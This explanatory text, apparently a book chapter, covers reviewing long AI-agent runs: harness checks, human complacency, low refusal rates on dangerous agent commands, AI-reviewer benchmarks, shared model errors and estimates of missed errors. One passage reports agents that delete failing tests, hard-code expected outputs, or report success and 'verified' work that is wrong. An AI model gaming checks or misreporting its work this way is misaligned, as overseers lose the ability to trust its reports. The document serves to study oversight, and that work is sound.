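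| Throughout | The harness sets an invoice aside after three failed attempts, and stops the run when 20 are on hold | Loops, problems that affect many invoices |
| In the morning | The accountant answers the agent's questions and releases the payments | Doubtful cases, payments that should not go out |
| During payment | The harness uses a stored key based on the supplier and invoice number | Duplicate payments |

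If each reading is wrong 1% of the time, the three readings will disagree on about 3% of invoices. The accountant then has about six to check together in the morning. A blurred scan could cause the same error in all three readings, so the program also compares them with the company's own records.

Suppose the agent applies the wrong tax rule to foreign suppliers. The readings can all be correct, so the audit after ten invoices is probably the first check that would catch the error. The harness then returns the agent to the start with a note about the correct rule, and the agent has only ten invoices to redo. If none of the first ten invoices comes from a foreign supplier, the error could affect up to 50 invoices before the next audit. The accountant can avoid this by putting one invoice of each type at the beginning.

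If the bank doesn't confirm a payment, the harness sends the same request again with the same key, without involving the model. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the harness leaves the payment for the accountant, because a payment that went through may not show in the bank's records yet. The plan can still fail when all the evidence is wrong in the same way. If someone has forged an invoice along with the matching purchase order and delivery record, every automatic check will approve the payment.

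## Reviewing the finished work

In the invoice plan, the accountant starts the morning with a short list of doubtful cases. Most long runs leave the reviewer with far more to read and no such list. A late review can't recover the work an agent has already built on an error, but it is often the last chance to stop the error from reaching a customer. Human reviewers miss many errors at this stage. AI reviewers can read the whole record, but they also miss many, often the same ones the agent missed.

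### Why people miss errors

Reading everything takes more time than most reviewers have. If each step of a 500-step run adds 750 words of actions and results to the log, the log has 375,000 words and takes 25 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 450 days.

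Attention also falls when errors are rare. Psychologists study this with search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to wandering attention.

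Reading an agent's log differs from searching a picture, so these figures won't carry over exactly. If the pattern does, reviewers will miss a larger share of the errors when the agent is more reliable. The more reliable agent is still the better choice, because fewer errors will be missed in total. At Wolfe's rates, a reviewer of 1,000 items would miss 35 of 500 errors if half the items were wrong, and 3 of 10 if 1% were.

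People also come to trust a system that usually works. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and changed every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at noticing what the automation had missed. People noticed the automation's failures very well when monitoring it was their only task.

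*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that both experts and beginners over-trust automation, and that training and instructions do not prevent people from following a faulty automated aid. Telling a reviewer to be careful is therefore a weak measure, and giving the reviewer time with no other task is more promising.

### How closely people check agents

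Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who didn't know what it measured. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command.

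The testers refused only 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, built to replace manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in their own projects. Even so, a refusal rate this low gives little reason to count a long series of approvals as review.

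When Claude instead presents a plan for the whole task, people reject it 39% of the time. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, but a plan is also easier to judge than a single command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

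Developers who carefully review an agent's code are often less careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they use agents more. Many respondents found supervising agents mentally demanding, although most said agents had reduced their workload.

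The survey records what developers say they do and doesn't measure how many defects they find. Wu and colleagues summarize earlier research that gives some reason for concern. In one study, developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In another, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

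### What a long run hands over

A failed run often looks finished. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In 44 runs, a check had approved faulty work. Some of these checks accepted an invented fact, and others confirmed a wrong decision by working from the same inputs. In six of these runs, one agent had passed on a garbled version of the task, and the check approved an answer to the wrong question. A final report that describes the work as "verified" is therefore weak evidence that the work is correct, unless it also states what the agent checked and against what.

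The agent writes its final report from its own context, so the report repeats any false belief the agent still holds. In Li's experiment, agents that had repeated an action usually reported success anyway. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, argues that many people who describe successful long runs haven't noticed the failures. Gorman, who trains software developers, says that agents declare success after deleting failing tests or writing code that just returns the expected values. He gives no figures, and his conclusion that nobody has shown reliable long unsupervised runs is too strong for work with a strict checker, such as the Fermat proofs. But his explanation that people missed the failures fits work that nobody tested independently.

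A problem may become visible far from its cause, and a reviewer who finds one cause may miss others. In 34 of the 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. The agent's reasoning could help explain such cases, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### How well AI reviewers find the error

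An AI reviewer doesn't get bored and can read a log in minutes. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tests how well such reviewers judge individual steps. It contains 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent steps, drawn from research questions, tool use and customer service. Two people independently labelled every step as correct, neutral or harmful, and agreed on 89% of them.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labelled 82% of the steps correctly. It located the first error, or correctly found no error, in 66% of trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories, accuracy at locating the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

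These runs were short by current standards, averaging fewer than 16 agent steps in every category. Some of the decline is expected because a longer run gives the reviewer more steps to choose from. The benchmark doesn't show how much further accuracy would fall over hundreds of steps. The models also tended to label too many steps as correct, so their approval is weaker evidence than it may seem.

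Another benchmark, *Who&When*, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with human labels for the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The shorter runs average 9 steps and the longer ones 29. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the reported accuracy at identifying the decisive step was 25.5% on the shorter runs and 8.8% on the longer ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for newer models.

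| | Right step, shorter runs | Right step, longer runs | Right agent, longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

The percentages match test sets of 63 shorter and 28 longer runs, so the gap between the best and worst scores on the longer runs is only four runs. The improvement since 2025 is large, but a reviewer who relied on any of these models to find the decisive step in a longer run would be wrong most of the time.

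Some of the labels may be wrong or incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that in 25 of the 58 longer runs, the harness produced the final answer after a content filter had blocked a call to the model. In 21 of those 25, the human annotators blamed a different agent from the one whose call was blocked, so a model that correctly pointed to the blocked call would lose marks.

A high score for an AI reviewer can also mean little. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always named the last step as the error. On customer-service runs, the rule was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most failures came from agents that gave up and the labels by convention placed the error at the point of giving up. Replaying the run confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did about as well as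 chance. Comparisons of AI reviewers should therefore include the score of a rule that doesn't read the run.

Naagarajan and Streif also used a model, Mistral-24B, to judge whether each run had succeeded. It labeled 99% of them failures, the opposite of the bias in AgentProcessBench. Ranking the runs by the model's stated probability of failure worked no better than chance. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message. A team should therefore test a reviewer on runs with known outcomes, including successful ones, before relying on it.

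Weak reviewers may have more information than their answers show. When Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, it found the right step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model itself named it in no more than 14%. The classifier may have done this partly by learning where in a run the labels tend to fall. *StepFinder* (2026), a system trained for this task, also beat prompted models, especially on the longer runs.

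### Errors that reviewers share

A fresh session of the same model can review the work without seeing the original session's mistaken reasoning, but it has the same training, so it is likely to accept a wrong fact or bad programming habit that the model learned. A model from another company may have learned the same mistakes, because companies train on many of the same texts.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so this overlap may grow as models improve.

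In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of the correlation comes from unexpected events that every forecaster misses, but those events also raise the correlation among humans. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculated that 17 models answering questions about images had less statistical power than three independent voters.

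Using a reviewer from a different model family helps somewhat, but models from different families still tend to make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models that judged the same claims. With one method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

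*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each, 150 in total. A fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (57%), while two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64 (43%).

Much of that gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. A weak reviewer from another company is not a good substitute for a strong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found 20% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for a fresh session of Claude.

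The results have other problems. Claude's three rounds of fresh reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison uses only the best round. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. Roughly 70% of the findings didn't match any planted error. Some may have been real defects in the original work, but a person would still have to sort them. In 136 cases, a reviewer wrongly objected that a tool or feature did not exist.

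### When checking is easier than doing

Review can still be useful despite these findings, because checking a result can take far less work than producing it. Finding the cause of a wrong total in a set of accounts may take hours, but adding up the column again takes seconds. Lean didn't need to discover a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to check one. For many jobs, a reviewer also doesn't need to find the decisive step, only to judge whether the result is good enough to use.

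The best evidence that AI review can catch dangerous actions is Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 commands. Anthropic also had a separate company, Apollo Research, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After improvements based on some of these attacks, the check missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. Both tests used actions chosen to be harmful, which are probably easier to recognize than an honest mistake in a spreadsheet.

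AI reviewers can also choose among finished results. Fan and colleagues had a model pick one of eight attempts at each research question by judging the outcome and then the individual steps. The best reviewer, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on, chose a correct attempt 64% of the time. Voting, which takes the most common answer, was right 49% of the time, and a perfect reviewer would have reached 77%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, which would make the gain over voting eight questions. Three of the five reviewers scored at most about two percentage points above voting, and one of those three scored below it.

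In Song's main experiment, two AI reviews together found more than half of the planted errors and took very little human time. In a smaller test on 12 news articles, six reviews by two models together found 86%. A team that had planned no review would gain a lot from either approach, as long as it didn't assume the reviews had found every error.

Checking is harder when the result is a judgment. To decide whether an agent chose the right research question, a reviewer may need to know almost as much as someone who could do the work.

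### How to review a long run

The reviewer should look at what the run changed before reading the agent's report, because reading the report first makes it easy to accept any false claims in it. The reviewer should start by rereading the original request, then open the finished file, run the program or query the database. A harness can also list every change the agent made outside its own workspace. For the run with the renamed account, that list would have had two entries, the new name and the misdirected message, and both were errors. The reviewer can then read the report and investigate any point where it disagrees with what they found.

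In the second stage, the reviewer traces the most important claims back to observations in the full log. In 25 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that the fault began with something an agent had invented. Some agents claimed a result they had never looked up. Others gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool reported success anyway. A reviewer who searches the log for the source of such a claim will find only the agent's own text.

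If the log does contain a source, the reviewer has to read it, because agents also misread pages and tool results. An agent can also quote a bad source accurately. If a search returned last year's price, the wrong figure will match the log, and the reviewer can only catch the error by checking another source. After finding an error, the reviewer should check everything that relied on it, then keep looking for unrelated errors.

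Nobody can trace every claim in a large result, so the reviewer should give priority to the claims that matter most. Suppose a market report contains 400 figures, and its main recommendation depends on 20 of them. The reviewer can check all 20, then a random 60 of the other 380. If all 60 are right, up to 17 of the 380 could be wrong, at 95% confidence. That uncertainty may be acceptable for background figures, but not for the 20 that support the recommendation. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the figures that look suspicious can't use the result to estimate how many of the others are wrong.

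An AI reviewer can read the rest of the log and rank the passages that most need a person's attention. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their own monitor this way because it raises many false alarms when failures are rare. The person should also check a few randomly chosen passages that the AI did not flag. Otherwise, the AI reviewer becomes another automated system that people trust because it usually seems to work.

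### Measuring what a review misses

A reviewer's *recall* is the share of existing errors that the reviewer finds. A clean review is good evidence that the work has few errors only if the reviewer has high recall. Recall is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of the errors. One solution is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

Suppose a colleague hides ten errors in a copy of the work, and the reviewer finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. The reviewer's recall is about 70%, so the work probably had 20 real errors, of which six remain. With only ten planted errors, however, the true recall could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would leave between 1 and 26 real errors. Planting more errors, or combining the results of several reviews, narrows the range. The colleague needs to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure none reaches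 the final version.

Planted errors can also make people more attentive. Airport security systems project false images of weapons into bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find rare ones. Participants searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, participants found more Ts in the ordinary displays.

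This is encouraging because several other remedies have failed, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them where they hadn't looked. But the benefit depended on how similar the planted targets were to the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, planting one did much less to help people find the other. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases did not improve detection over having a second reader.

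Errors planted to test a reviewer should resemble the agent's real ones. Typing mistakes are easy to plant, but finding them is weak evidence that the reviewer would notice a misunderstood instruction. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors but only 21% of the missing features. Errors caught in earlier runs are a good source of realistic examples.

Two reviewers make it possible to estimate the number of errors without planting any. The method comes from counting wild animals by catching, marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Both reviewers examine all of the work without seeing each other's findings. If the first finds n₁ errors, the second finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

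N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and a second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about 4 remain. The estimate is rough with numbers this small. With 5 errors in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 remaining.

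The method assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is just as easy for the second to find as any other. Shared blind spots break this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the work also contains ten errors that neither reviewer can notice, their counts are still 12, 10 and 6, and the formula still gives 20. But the real total is 30, and 14 errors remain.

Two of the experiments above make it possible to check the formula, because the researchers knew the true totals. In Anthropic's experiment, the two reviewers were the human testers and the automated check, and both caught the same 137 commands.

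| | Found by first reviewer | Found by second | Found by both | Estimated total | True total | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song: Claude and GPT-5.4 | 56 | 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 | 17 | 65 |
| Anthropic: people and automated check | 143 | 937 | 137 | 978 | 1,053 | 35 | 110 |

In both cases, the formula accounted for less than a third of the errors that remained. The second case is surprising because people and software seem like very different reviewers. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check had blocked, but only 5% of those it had allowed. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognize as dangerous.

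The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on the calculations and the other on the text, they will find few of the same errors even if both do their jobs perfectly. When both reviewers cover everything, the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. If that minimum is more errors than the user can accept, the work needs another round of correction. If the estimate is close to zero, the user should still compare the most important results with evidence that neither reviewer has seen.
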